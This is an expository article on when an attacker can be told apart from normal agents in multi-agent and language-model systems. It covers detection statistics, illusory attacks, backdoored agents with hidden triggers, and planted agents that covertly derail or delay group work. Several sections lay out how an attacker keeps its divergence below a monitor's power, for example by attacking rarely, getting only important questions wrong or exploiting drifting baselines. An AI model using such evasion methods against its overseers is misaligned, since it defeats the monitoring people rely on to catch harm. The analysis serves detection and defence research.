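# When an attacker can be told apart from normal agents in a multi-agent system

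## What it means to detect an attacker among normal agents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or changes to a shared environment. The agents can be programs, robots or language models, and they may work on a common task. One of them, the attacker, can work against the others while looking much like them. Detecting an attacker means deciding, from a record of what the agents did, whether the group included an attacker or only normal agents.

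In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a small system of this kind. Seven language-model agents receive the same mathematics problem. Each writes an answer, and over six rounds they exchange answers with their neighbours and revise. Four agents run on a stronger model (gpt-4o-mini) and two on a weaker one (gpt-3.5-turbo). An adversary controls the seventh, which sends stored answers from a weak model and reports complete confidence if the protocol requires a confidence score. Before any discussion, the strong agents solved about 80% of the problems and the weak ones about 25%.

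The seventh agent is the *attacker*. An attacker is an agent, or several agents under one control, that follows a harmful policy instead of the one its operator intended. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that an agent uses to choose its next action. The *observer* must decide whether an attacker is present, and could be an engineer reading logs or one of the other six agents. The observer works from a *trace*, which is the part of the agents' actions, messages and timing that it records. In this system, the trace might contain seven answers per round but not the reasoning behind them. The *baseline* is the probability distribution of traces when every agent is normal.

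That baseline includes many mistakes, because the two weak agents are normal and get three in four problems wrong. Discussion can add to these mistakes. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that honest models in a debate frequently switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in response to their peers, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. So a wrong answer, or a switch from right to wrong, is evidence against an agent only to the extent that attackers produce more of them than normal agents do.

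### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

Detection is a choice between two hypotheses. Under H₀, every agent is normal and the trace comes from the baseline distribution, P. Under H₁, an attacker is present and the trace comes from a different distribution, Q. A test is a rule that assigns every possible trace to one of the two hypotheses. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) sets up the problem this way for attackers who tamper with what an agent sees, and the same setup works for attackers who are among the agents.

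When all the agents are normal, the observer either correctly stays quiet or raises a false alarm. When an attacker is present, the observer either correctly raises the alarm or misses the attacker. The *false alarm rate* α is the probability of an alarm when there is no attacker or, in a test of a single agent, the probability of flagging a normal one. The *miss rate* β is the probability of no alarm when there is an attacker, and the detection rate is 1 − β.

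Neyman and Pearson (1933) developed the theory behind such tests in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Their "rule of behaviour" is to calculate a number x from the observed facts, reject the hypothesis if x exceeds a fixed value x₀, and accept it otherwise. They claim only that following the rule limits how often we will be wrong in the long run, not that it shows whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case.

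Suppose, for illustration, that an observer grades nine independent answers from one agent, and that a normal agent gets each answer wrong with probability 1/3 and an attacker with probability 2/3. The observer counts the wrong answers and flags the agent if the count reaches a threshold. The binomial distribution then gives the probability of flagging a normal agent and the probability of missing an attacker.

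| Wrong answers needed to flag the agent | False alarm rate α | Miss rate β | Detection rate 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 62.3% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 4 or more | 35.0% | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 5 or more | 14.5% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| 6 or more | 4.2% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| 7 or more | 0.8% | 62.3% | 37.7% |

Raising the threshold from five to six cuts false alarms by more than two thirds, but the observer then misses 35% of attackers instead of 14.5%. With nine answers, no threshold makes both errors small. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice of threshold to an old question about courts, whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals, so mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the balance "must be left to the investigator". The choice of threshold also depends on how rare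 attackers are, which the table leaves out.

Working detectors have the same structure. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an observer with white-box access, meaning access to an agent's internal states (black-box access is access to outward behaviour only). The researchers run the system without attackers, collect the language models' internal activations, and average these into a single reference vector. Instead of counting wrong answers, the detector gives each agent a score of one minus the cosine similarity between its current activation and that reference, so the score grows as the angle between the two vectors widens. The detector flags any agent whose score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set on validation data to balance false positives against false negatives.

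### Measuring how far apart two behaviours are

The error rates in the table come from the gap between 1/3 and 2/3. For behaviour in general, two quantities measure the gap.

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the set of possible traces is finite, it equals half the sum of the differences, trace by trace:

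TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no trace in common. A single answer from the agent above behaves like a biased coin. Under P it comes up wrong or right with probabilities (1/3, 2/3), and under Q with probabilities (2/3, 1/3). So

TV = ½ (|1/3 − 2/3| + |2/3 − 1/3|) = 1/3

Franzmeyer and colleagues use the same coin in an example. An environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker always swaps the state the agent sees, so the agent observes the two states with frequencies 2/3 and 1/3.

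The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap any test can achieve between its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate (Tulsiani 2025, *Information and Coding Theory*). An observer who sees one answer and flags the agent if it is wrong catches an attacker 2/3 of the time and accuses a normal agent 1/3 of the time, a gap of 1/3. With nine answers, flagging the agent if at least five are wrong catches an attacker 85.5% of the time and accuses a normal agent 14.5% of the time. The gap is 0.71, which equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of nine answers.

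The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures evidence per observation. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses (the log-likelihood ratio), then average over outcomes as they occur under one of them:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

For the coin,

D(P‖Q) = (1/3) ln (1/2) + (2/3) ln 2 = (1/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.231 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. In base 2, which Tulsiani uses, the same quantity is 1/3 of a bit. Each right answer doubles the odds that the agent is normal, and each wrong answer halves them. A normal agent gives two right answers for every wrong one, so the odds rise by an average of a third of a doubling per answer. Over nine independent answers, that averages three doublings, a factor of eight. KL divergence adds up across independent observations, but total variation cannot because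 it never exceeds 1.

KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q, although the symmetry of the coin hides this. The asymmetry is clearer in the seven-agent system. The group averages that Lee and colleagues report are possible only if the seventh agent scored zero throughout, either because it was always wrong or because they marked it as wrong. If an attacker is always wrong and an honest weak agent is right one time in four, evidence that the attacker is the attacker builds slowly, at ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 nats per wrong answer. A single right answer proves that an agent is not this attacker, so the divergence is infinite when the weak agent's distribution comes first.

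Lee and colleagues class both the weak agents and the attacker as "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for components that may send unreliable information, and say the other agents can't distinguish the two. Their aim is to keep bad answers from spreading, so the source of a bad answer hardly matters to them. But whether the two can be told apart depends on what information the observer has. The other agents have no answer key, but an observer with one could grade twenty problems, and the weak agent would get all twenty wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

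### Presence, identity and intent

People use "detecting an attacker" to mean determining whether an attacker is present, which agent it is, or whether it intended harm. Choosing between H₀ and H₁ addresses only the first question.

Naming the attacker, or *identification*, is harder because a normal agent that believes a lie will repeat it, which makes its own messages look bad. *PropGuard* (2026), a detector for systems of language-model agents, uses a model to diagnose suspicious agents one at a time and attribute the problem to the agent itself, its incoming messages, or a corrupted tool. If an agent has adopted a compromised neighbour's position, PropGuard marks it as compromised too, with "message" as the source. Under the definition of an attacker given above, that agent is a victim because it still follows the policy its operator intended, though there may be good reason to stop it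 from passing the lie on.

Intent is even harder to detect. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted agents with hidden harmful instructions in groups where every agent ran on the same model. Some argued for a defensible but inferior solution. Others shifted the discussion to a related task nobody had asked for, presented false information as fact, or dragged the work out with needless checking. All of them stayed fluent and in role. They differed from clumsy agents in their instructions, which the observer couldn't see because it had only the task and what the agents wrote.

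A robot whose position sensor has failed reports false positions to its teammates. It is not an attacker, because it still follows the right policy, but its reports differ from any baseline built on working sensors. A test that flags the robot correctly detects unusual behaviour, but the observer would be wrong to conclude from this that the robot is an attacker. According to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), most methods for detecting attacks on sensors in industrial control systems cannot tell an attack from a faulty measurement.

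One remedy is to model faults as well as attacks. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, do this for machinery whose commands an attacker can alter. In their simulated system, which has two state variables, false commands can only push the state along the direction (3, 2), while a physical fault pushes it along (2, 5). A filter estimates the unexplained push, and the test classifies it by which of the two lines is closer. For example, a push of (3, 2) lies on the attack line and about 2.04 from the fault line, so the test classifies it as an attack.

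This works only if the sensors are trustworthy, engineers know in advance which way faults push the system, and a fault and an attack never happen at once. If false commands can push the system the same way a real fault does, Roy and Dey call the attack "fault-mimicking", and their criterion can't separate the two. Even when the criterion works, it identifies only the route by which the disturbance entered. A bug that made uncompromised control software send wrong commands would also push along (3, 2), so the criterion would classify it as an attack.

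An agent can be compromised before it has done anything harmful. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) points to models with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that produces malicious behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. Such an agent already counts as an attacker because the policy it follows is harmful, but it may behave exactly like a normal agent until the trigger appears. If the trigger appears in one task in a thousand, independently each time, an observer who watches a hundred tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing only normal behaviour. If an agent counted as an attacker only once it had done something harmful, detection could never come before the harm. White-box access might help if the backdoor leaves some mark on the agent's internal states before it is triggered.

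An honest agent can look suspicious because its role is unusual. An agent that reviews the others' work, for example, may object constantly, ask for checks and seldom propose anything. This is ordinary for a reviewer but looks very strange against a baseline pooled over all agents. A separate baseline for each role could fix this, but a rare role supplies few normal runs to build one from. Xu and colleagues keep a separate reference for each underlying model. For systems without fixed rounds, where agents may be coordinators, workers or reviewers, they describe one fixed reference. They assume that high-level reasoning patterns stay consistent across tasks, which may not hold for an agent with an unusual but honest role. *PropGuard* instructs its diagnosing model not to mark an agent that shows genuine uncertainty or discusses several viewpoints without pushing a specific wrong answer. This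 protects honest agents that express doubt, but it also protects an attacker that learns to sound like them.

Xie and colleagues tested a malicious counterpart to the reviewer, an attacker that causes delay by acting as a meticulous, risk-averse contributor. It leaves the final answer about as good as before but increases time and cost. If this attacker produces each possible trace with the same probability as an honest reviewer does, the total variation distance between them is 0, and any test will flag the two equally often. Their different purposes matter to detection only if they change the probability of something the observer records, for instance if the honest reviewer stops objecting when the work is right but the attacker finds one more thing to check. An observer can also look for such differences by questioning the agents, as Xie and colleagues did with staged questionnaires meant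 to reveal concealed aims. The answers become part of the trace, and they help to the extent that agents with concealed aims answer differently from agents without them.

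## When observed behaviour can reveal an attacker

A short statistical argument shows how much an attacker's purpose must change the trace before an observer can notice, and how long the observer must watch. It assumes that the observer knows both the baseline P and the attack's distribution Q exactly, which no real observer does. If this observer cannot detect the attack, neither can anyone else working from the same trace.

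1. Among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the likelihood-ratio test misses the fewest attackers. It raises the alarm on the traces x for which Q(x)/P(x) is highest.
2. Every test obeys α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q), and the best likelihood-ratio test achieves equality.
3. The total variation distance is at most √(D(P‖Q)/2).
4. So if an attacker's traces follow the baseline exactly, every test has α + β = 1, which is no better than guessing. If the divergence is small, α + β stays close to 1.

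### The best test and its limit

Neyman and Pearson proved the first step. Adding a trace x to the list of traces that trigger an alarm raises the false alarm rate by P(x) and the detection rate by Q(x). An observer with a limit on the false alarm rate therefore does best by adding the traces with the highest likelihood ratio, Q(x)/P(x), first. In the earlier example, a normal agent gets each answer wrong with probability 1/3 and an attacker with probability 2/3. A sequence of nine answers with k wrong then has a likelihood ratio of 2^(2k − 9), which is 1/2 for four wrong answers, 2 for five and 8 for six. The ratio depends only on k, so the observer can run the best test by counting wrong answers, without looking at their order.

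The second step follows because total variation distance is the largest gap any test can achieve between its detection rate and its false alarm rate. For nine answers the total variation distance is 0.71, so any test's miss rate and false alarm rate add up to at least 0.29.

Total variation is awkward to compute for long traces, whereas KL divergence adds up over independent observations. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), a paper on hiding radio signals in noise, therefore uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. For a single answer, the bound is 0.340, close to the true total variation of 0.333. For nine answers, the total divergence is 2.08 and the bound is 1.02, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. The inequality can therefore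 be used to prove that an attack is well hidden, but not that it is visible. With a total divergence of 0.02, for example, total variation is at most 0.1 and α + β is at least 0.9, so an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate catches at most 15% of attackers.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give α = β = 1/2 for the case of zero divergence, which is slightly wrong because zero divergence implies only that α + β = 1. An observer who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to raise an alarm does have α = β = 1/2, but one who never raises an alarm has α = 0 and β = 1, and one who raises it at random 3% of the time has α = 3% and β = 97%.

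### How evidence grows with observation

An observer can detect even a small difference in behaviour with enough observations. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the lowest possible miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate α shrinks exponentially with the number n of independent observations, with an exponent equal to the KL divergence per observation.

For the two coins, the miss rate therefore falls roughly as exp(−0.231 n), so it roughly halves with every three answers. The table compares this rate with exact binomial values, using a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5%.

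| Answers graded | Wrong answers needed to flag the agent | False alarm rate α | Miss rate β | exp(−0.231 n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 4.2% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 25 | 13 | 4.2% | 1 in 24 | 1 in 320 |
| 50 | 23 | 4.2% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 104,000 |
| 100 | 42 | 4.3% | 1 in 7.8 million | 1 in 11 billion |

The exponential describes only the long-run decline, and actual miss rates are well above what it predicts. To keep false alarms down, the observer has to set the threshold above a normal agent's average by a margin that grows as √n. Between 50 and 100 answers, each extra answer cuts the miss rate by about 16%, compared with 21% in the limit. A hundred answers are still plenty to detect an attacker this blatant.

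Subtler attackers are much harder to detect. An attacker who is wrong half the time is half as far from the baseline as the previous attacker, but each answer provides only 0.057 nats of evidence, about a quarter as much.

### The square-root limit on rare attacks

Suppose the attacker behaves normally most of the time. At each step it draws its action from Q with probability e and from P otherwise, so the observer sees the mixture M = (1 − e)P + eQ. For small e,

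D(P‖M) ≈ (e²/2) Σₓ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

The divergence has no term linear in e because probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the attacker adds to some outcomes it takes from others. For the coins, the sum is (1/3)²/(1/3) + (1/3)²/(2/3) = 1/2, so the divergence per step is about e²/4.

If the attacker's total divergence is limited to 0.02, α + β stays at 0.9 or more. Over n steps, the attacker reaches that limit when ne²/4 = 0.02, so e = √(0.08/n) and the expected number of bad actions is ne = √(0.08n). That is about 28 in 10,000 steps and 283 in a million, so the attacker can hide only ten times as many bad actions in a hundred times as many steps.

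This is because chance variation also grows as √n. In 10,000 answers, a normal agent gets 3,333 wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 47. The 28 bad actions add about nine wrong answers, because an action drawn from Q is wrong with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for one drawn from P. In a million answers, the standard deviation is 471 and the attacker adds about 94 wrong answers. In both cases, the attacker raises the number of wrong answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

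Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved the corresponding law for radio. A sender, Alice, transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, measures the channel n times and decides whether he is hearing only noise. Alice can send on the order of √n bits while keeping Willie's α + β above any chosen level below 1. If the number of bits she tries to send grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie detects her almost surely using only a power meter, or Bob can't decode the message reliably.

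Alice and Bob need a shared secret for this, and the attacker needs one too. An observer who knew which 28 steps were bad could ignore the other 9,972 and collect about 6.5 nats of evidence instead of 0.02. So an attacker who attacks only on one recognisable kind of task loses much of the protection of attacking rarely.

An observer will eventually detect an attacker who keeps e constant. At e = 1%, the attacker adds 33 wrong answers in 10,000, or 0.7 standard deviations. In a million answers it adds 3,333, about seven standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the normal and attacker averages gives false-alarm and miss rates of about 0.02% each. But the attacker can take many bad actions before it is caught, and it takes more of them when e is lower. If the observer acts after three nats of evidence, or odds of about 20 to 1, an attacker with e = 10% is caught after about 1,200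 steps and 120 bad actions. At e = 1%, this takes about 120,000 steps and 1,200 bad actions.

### Actions that normal agents never take

The square-root limit assumes that bad actions also occur in the baseline. If normal agents never take some action, P(x) is zero and the divergence formula no longer applies. The observer can flag the agent the first time the action appears, with no risk of a false alarm, and misses the attacker only if the action never appears, which has probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To keep its chance of detection to 10%, an attacker can take an average of only about 0.1 such actions over the whole period, whether that is 10,000 steps or a million.

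Human readers show a similar pattern with text. For *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew the possible attacks inspected responses from language models. They detected attacks that insert formulaic phrases 95% to 100% of the time, but an attack that only makes responses longer just 49% of the time. Ordinary responses are often long and seldom contain the stock phrases. (The 49% means little without the rate at which the annotators flagged untouched responses.)

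Normal agents may take an action that never appears in the baseline. If an action is absent from 10,000 independent normal steps, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a normal agent would take it about 300 times in a million steps.

### A known baseline, a fixed attack and enough samples

An observer who doesn't know P or Q can do no better than one who does, so the limits above also apply to real observers. The claim that enough observation exposes any attacker who departs from the baseline is less certain to hold for them.

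The square-root limit holds only if the observer knows the baseline. Suppose a normal agent's error rate drifts between 1/3 and 1/3 + 0.01 as tasks change, and the observer can't tell which rate applies. When the true rate is 1/3, an attacker can take bad actions in 3% of steps and stay within the normal range. That is 300 bad actions in 10,000 steps and 30,000 in a million, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square root. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes the same effect in radio. If the noise power fluctuates at random, even within bounds, a sender can transmit hidden bits at a constant rate because the observer has no constant baseline to compare with.

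The likelihood-ratio test also needs a fixed attack, because the ratio contains Q. An observer who counts mistakes will pass an attacker who makes unusually few to gain trust, and an attacker who knows the test can look for such gaps. The main difficulty is that some possible attacks are arbitrarily close to the baseline, so no fixed number of observations is enough for all of them. The number of possible attacks matters less. An observer can run a separate test for each of a thousand attacks and raise every threshold by ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which requires about 30 more answers at the coins' rate. Not knowing when an attack will happen also makes detection harder. Willie has to monitor a much longer period than the transmission itself, and Bash and colleagues report that this lets Alice send more.

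Finally, the observer needs enough independent samples. If an agent gets nine answers wrong because of a single misunderstanding, they may provide little more evidence than one wrong answer. Some attacks need only one action, so the harm is complete before any evidence has accumulated.

Someone hiding a message in an image can also avoid the square-root limit, because they replace part of the image, while Alice can only add her signal to the noise. Bash and colleagues note that a sender with a complete statistical model of the original image can hide an amount proportional to n, because the altered image can have the same statistics. An agent chooses its own actions, so it may be able to do the same. Suppose the trace records only whether each answer is right or wrong. An attacker could get the important questions wrong, take extra care over the rest, and keep its overall error rate at 1/3.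 As long as its mistakes are otherwise as random as a normal agent's, the divergence is zero however many important questions it gets wrong.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. Their attacker alters what a victim agent observes, and the victim is also the observer, using its own observations and actions. An *ε-illusory attack* minimises the victim's reward while keeping the divergence D(P‖Q) at most ε, where P is the distribution of the victim's whole sequence of observations and actions without the attack and Q is the distribution with it. A *perfect illusory attack* changes some observations but keeps the divergence at exactly zero.

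Their simplest example is the two-state environment described earlier, which starts in one state with probability 1/3 and in the other with probability 2/3. The victim chooses an action based on the state it sees and receives an average return of 1 when nobody interferes. A plain attacker that always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but also swaps how often the victim sees each state. The perfect illusory attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the more common one. The victim then sees the rarer state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attacker, and its average return is 1/6. (A reward of 2 for the right action in the rarer state, 1/2 in the more common one and nothing for a wrong action would give these returns.) This undetectable attacker therefore does five-sixths as much damage as the plain one.

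The paper gives the divergence of the plain attack as about 0.11. The observed states have the same probabilities as the two coins, so the correct figure is 0.231 nats, more than twice as large. The victim's action doesn't change this figure, because the action depends only on what the victim observes.

The researchers then attacked trained agents in four simulated environments. The agents had to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), swing a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and make two simulated bodies move forward (Hopper and HalfCheetah). For the perfect attack, the researchers showed the victim a mirror image of the true starting state, then simulated how that false state would respond to the victim's actions. The victim's observations therefore followed the environment's normal dynamics but didn't show its true state. A detector trained on normal runs looked for anomalies, with its threshold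 set to give a 3% false alarm rate per episode. The table gives the victim's average return, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. SA-MDP is an earlier learned attack that limits only the size of each change.

| Environment | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
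| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as it flagged normal episodes, as the theory implies. How much damage the attacks gave up to stay hidden varied a lot. In CartPole the perfect attack did nearly as much damage as SA-MDP, while in Hopper it lowered the victim's score by 279 points, compared with 1,720 for SA-MDP. The comparison isn't quite even, because the perfect attacks were allowed to make larger changes (a limit of 1 instead of 0.2).

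The ε-illusory results are weaker evidence of concealment than they look. The attackers limited an approximation of the divergence, which the researchers adjusted to this detector's sensitivity in each environment, so a different test might do better. The 0% alarm rate in HalfCheetah suggests testing for an absence of false alarms. Normal episodes set off the detector 3.1% of the time, so 200 in a row would pass without an alarm only about 0.2% of the time, and an observer who saw such a run would have good grounds for suspicion.

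Ten people also watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video without an attack. They reliably detected the older attacks, but marked ε-illusory episodes as suspicious about as often as normal ones. The difference between ε-illusory and normal episodes was not statistically significant, but a study with only ten participants could miss a real difference.

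Later work still aims for stealth but does not always guarantee it. *CIVA* (2026), which studies agents that plan with learned visual models, includes a version of the illusory attack for comparison. This version penalises the distance between each altered frame and a predicted clean frame, whereas the original attack limited the divergence between whole sequences. Frames that each look plausible can still form an implausible sequence, so the penalty does not limit how well a test over many frames could detect the attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures stealth by running two detectors on 1,000 altered states per attack. Low detection rates from these two detectors do not show that the attack would evade the best test.

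### What concealment costs the attacker

If the trace records the harm itself, as a loss between 0 and H, an attack can raise the average loss by at most H times the total variation distance. An undetectable attacker therefore does no extra harm on average, and one with a divergence budget of 0.02 adds at most a tenth of H. This limit does not apply to perfect illusory attacks, because the victim never sees the true state and Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it gets no separate reward signal while under attack. If the victim in the two-state example could see its returns, an average of 1/6 instead of 1 would soon expose the attacker.

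*Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) studies an attacker whose success is visible. A hostile player must reach a winning state with certainty while keeping the KL divergence between the distribution of its runs and that of an "average player" as small as possible. The average player represents normal agents and sometimes wins by accident. The opponent tries to make the divergence as large as possible. If the hostile player ever takes an action that the average player never takes, the divergence is infinite.

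In one of their examples, an attacker posing as a client tries to overload a server by making it process two requests at once. A real client with nothing in progress makes a request with probability 0.5. Just after the server accepts it, the client makes another with probability 0.1, and one step later with probability 0.3. If the server accepts every request, a greedy attacker makes two in a row. A real client does this with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so a single session gives ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats of evidence that the client is an attacker.

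A patient attacker is much harder to detect. With these probabilities, a real client who keeps going until it overloads the server or disconnects will overload it in about 57% of sessions. The attacker can copy the pattern of those sessions, including the waits, so that it differs from a real client only in always succeeding. Each session then yields only ln(1/0.57) ≈ 0.56 nats of evidence, and the observer needs six sessions to gather as much as one greedy session provides. No attacker who always succeeds can reveal less than this. In general, if normal agents cause the same outcome by accident with probability p, such an attacker reveals at least ln(1/p) nats per run. For an outcome that normally happens once in a thousand runs, this is at least 6.9 nats.

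The server can also make attackers easier to identify by choosing how it responds to requests. Karabag and colleagues compared a server that accepts or rejects requests at random with one that plays the best strategy in the game. The second identified hostile clients much more accurately, because it steered sessions into situations where attackers and real clients behave differently. The result assumes that both sides know the average player's policy and see every action.

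In their other example, a pursuit across a street grid, an attacker accepts more exposure where it matters. At a blocked intersection, the average player waits with probability 0.80. An attacker next to a pursuer who is also blocked waits with probability 0.74, which adds about 0.02 nats of exposure. If the pursuer is free to move, the attacker always crosses illegally, which adds about 1.6 nats.

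*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) considers an attacker who sits between a controller and the system it controls and replaces the controller's commands. The controller sees the resulting states but not the altered commands. Detection speed depends on the *information rate* I, the average KL divergence per step between how the system responds under attack and how it should respond to the original command. In continuous monitoring, the best achievable detection delay is about ln(T)/I steps, where T is the average time between false alarms. At the coins' rate of 0.231 nats and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is about 40 steps.

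Many earlier attacks limited the size of each change in the hope of staying hidden. Russo and Proutiere argue that this doesn't ensure stealth, because stealth depends on the size of the change relative to the system's own randomness. With Gaussian noise, a shift of 1 unit yields only 0.005 nats if the noise has a standard deviation of 10, while a shift of 0.1 yields 50 nats if the standard deviation is 0.01.

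One test used a simulated warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. One attacker limited the size of its changes to the orders, and another limited its information rate and chose its changes at random. When both were tuned to do similar damage, the second took roughly three times as long to detect. Random choice helps the attacker hide because a mixture of altered commands can resemble the system's normal variation more closely than any single altered command does.

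The same method lets a defender calculate the lowest information rate at which an attacker could reduce the average reward to a given level. The calculation uses an upper bound on the true rate, so the least detectable attack may be harder to detect than calculated. An operator with two controllers of similar quality could use this method to choose the one under which serious damage is harder to hide.

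## What the attacker and the observer know

The limits above depend on the trace, whose contents depend on what each side can see and do. An *information asymmetry* is a difference between what the attacker and the observer can see, know or compute. The attacker benefits if the trace leaves out its harmful behaviour, if only the attackers know who the attackers are, or if detecting them would take more computation than the observer has available. The observer benefits if it has a secret that the attacker would need to pass as normal.

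### What the observer sees

Observers often record a summary of what agents do instead of every action. Suppose two purchasing agents' daily spending is independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, and the observer sees only the total. If an attacker who controls both agents moves $20 of daily spending from one to the other, the distribution of the total doesn't change, so the attack is undetectable however long the observer watches. An observer who saw either agent's spending would catch the attack within days. The KL divergence between that agent's spending with and without the attack is the squared shift in the mean divided by twice the variance, which is 400/200 = 2 nats per day.

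An attacker who controls only one agent cannot offset its changes unless it can persuade the other agent to spend less. If it spends an extra $20 a day, the total gives the observer 1 nat of evidence per day, half as much as the agent's own account would. With 100 agents in the total, the evidence falls to 0.02 nats per day. By the data-processing inequality, a summary can never have a larger divergence than the full trace.

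Whether the hidden transfer matters depends on what the company cares about. If it cares only about total spending, the transfer does no harm. Chen, Kar and Moura (2017), in *Resilient Distributed Estimation Through Adversary Detection*, give conditions under which every undetected attack is harmless in this way.

In this setting, a network of agents estimates an unknown quantity, such as the position of a target. Each agent takes noisy measurements of part of the quantity, too little to work it out alone. In every round, an agent sends its current estimate to its neighbours, then adjusts the estimate towards theirs and towards the average of its own measurements. It raises a flag if a neighbour's estimate differs from its own by more than a threshold that shrinks over time. The attackers know the true value, the whole network and each other's identities, and they can send different messages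 to different neighbours.

The result has two conditions:

- The normal agents are connected, so that information can pass between any two of them without going through an attacker.
- The normal agents' measurements would together determine the quantity if there were no noise. If agent n measures Hₙθ plus noise, where θ is the unknown quantity and Hₙ is a matrix, then the sum of HₙᵀHₙ over the normal agents must be invertible.

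If both hold and no normal agent ever raises a flag, every normal agent's estimate converges to the true value with probability 1. A message that triggers no flag must be close to the receiver's estimate, so it can move that estimate only slightly. The attackers' influence shrinks towards zero as the threshold does, while the normal agents' measurements keep moving the estimates towards the true value.

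Without the second condition, the attackers can choose a false value that would give the normal agents the same measurements as the true one. They then behave as honest agents would if the false value were correct. If they also imitate ordinary sensor noise, the normal agents see exactly what they would see if the false value were true and nobody were attacking, so they raise no more flags than usual and all settle on the false value.

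Chen and colleagues simulated 500 robots locating a target in three dimensions. Of these, 340 measured the target's two horizontal coordinates and 160 measured its height. When all 160 height sensors were attackers, they shifted everyone's estimate of the height without triggering any flags. When only 80 were attackers, the same attack still spoiled the estimates, but the normal robots raised flags. The 80 attackers could avoid flags by keeping their messages close to their neighbours' estimates, but then the normal robots found the target. These results come from one run of each case, so they illustrate the theorem but do not show how often the method works.

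The number of attackers matters less than which agents they are. In principle, the theorem would still apply with 498 attackers, as long as the two normal robots were neighbours and one measured height while the other measured horizontal position. In a network with only one height sensor, the theorem would no longer apply if the robot with that sensor were an attacker, even if it were the only one.

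The guarantee also applies only in the long run. With the simulation settings, the threshold formula gives a starting value of more than 22 kilometres, although every robot knows the target is within 500 metres of a fixed point. The threshold takes about 340 rounds to fall below one kilometre, so robots that have to act in round 200 get almost no protection. After 1,500 rounds, it is still about 1.5 metres.

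A tighter threshold would cause more false alarms. In simulations, Chen and colleagues got low false alarm rates when the parameter that controls the threshold was 8 or less. Their proven bound on false alarms gets close to zero only when that parameter is between 1,000 and 2,000. At 1,000, the threshold would still be about 370 metres after 1,500 rounds. Chen and colleagues also assume that attackers never raise flags themselves, which makes sense for attackers who want to hide but not for those who want to shut the system down.

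An undetected attack must therefore be harmless when the normal agents' observations determine whatever the attacker wants to corrupt. The earlier limit on undetected harm, H times the total variation distance, holds for the same reason, since there the trace records the loss. An observer who can add only one sensor should measure something that matters and that the normal agents cannot otherwise infer.

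### What the observer keeps secret

An attacker can also fake the observations. In a replay attack, it records a machine's sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back to the operator while sending harmful commands. It doesn't need to know how the machine works. The abstract of Bruno Sinopoli's talk at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this to intruders who record and replay security videos. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (Ahmed et al., 2022) notes that if the machine is in a steady state, the replayed readings are statistically identical to true ones.

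*Physical watermarking* defends against this by having the controller add a small, secret random signal to its commands and store a copy. Real readings contain the machine's response to that signal, while recorded readings contain its response to an old one. Both look normal on their own, but the observer's trace also includes the secret signal, so the observer can check whether the readings depend on it.

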